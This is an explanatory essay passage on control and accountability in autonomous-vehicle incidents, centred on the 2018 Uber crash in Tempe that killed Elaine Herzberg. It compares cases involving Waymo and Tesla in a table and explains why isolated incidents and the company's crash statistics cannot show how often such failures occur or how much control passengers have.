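On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the car. Fortune (2019) reports that the car's automated braking system was disabled to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", and that Uber relied on its operator to intervene. So only Vasquez could have made the emergency stop.

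Prosecutors said the backup driver was streaming a television show on her phone, according to FOX 29's *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment*. She told the police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". The brake pedal could have given her control over this collision only if a driver watching the road could have seen Herzberg in time. In that case, she had the means to stop but was not ready to use it. No court decided between these accounts at a trial, because she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. Prosecutors had charged her with negligent homicide, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports.

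In 2019, a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The company settled with Herzberg's family and ended its tests in Arizona. A criminal court decides whether a defendant committed an offence, while a civil jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer, so the contrast with the verdict against Tesla does not show that the law on who controls such cars has changed. It was reasonable to hold Vasquez to account, because her job was to watch the road. But Uber made her attention the last safeguard, and experiments suggest that people who supervise a machine are slow to step in.

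Uber had arranged for a person to brake, but news reports described the death as the first involving a "fully autonomous" car. A reader could take that to mean that nobody was supposed to brake.

| Case | Who could change speed and path | Who could change route or destination | Time | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling Waymo, 2024 | The car. Staff could ask it to pull over | The rider and Waymo, though the car did not follow the route | About five minutes until it stopped circling | Waymo waived the fare |
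| School bus, Austin, 2026 | The car, after an agent's answer | Waymo, since nobody was aboard | Usually seconds for an answer | Investigation open |
| Blocked taxis | The car, and anyone standing in front of it | The rider, to no effect | Until the people leave or help arrives | The people blocking it, morally at least |
| Key Largo, 2019 | The driver, with Autopilot assisting | The driver | Three seconds of looking away use up the stopping distance | Tesla for 33 per cent, under appeal |
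| Tempe, 2018 | The car, but only the test driver for an emergency stop | Not in dispute | Disputed | The test driver in criminal law. Uber settled |

### Why the cases give no rates

One car that followed a wrong answer past a school bus would show that such cars do not always reject unsafe advice. A single case is not enough to tell how often they accept it, because that requires a count of all the wrong answers, including those that a car ignored without anybody hearing of it.

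Waymo was providing more than 150,000 trips a week when Johns's car went in circles. The rate of such incidents was below one in 150,000 if his was the only one that week, but about one in 1,500 if 99 other passengers had the same trouble and did not post a video. The news reports are consistent with either rate. They also leave out passengers who tapped "Pull over" and were out of the car 20 seconds later.

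Crash statistics do not measure how much control passengers have. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) covers sudden stops and wrong turns as well as crashes, and many of these incidents would not appear in a count of injuries. Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles it had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, and even if it is correct, it concerns safety. A passenger whose car circled a car park without injuring her would not be counted. To measure passengers' control, Waymo would have to publish how often they ask a car to pull over and how long it takes to stop and let them out.
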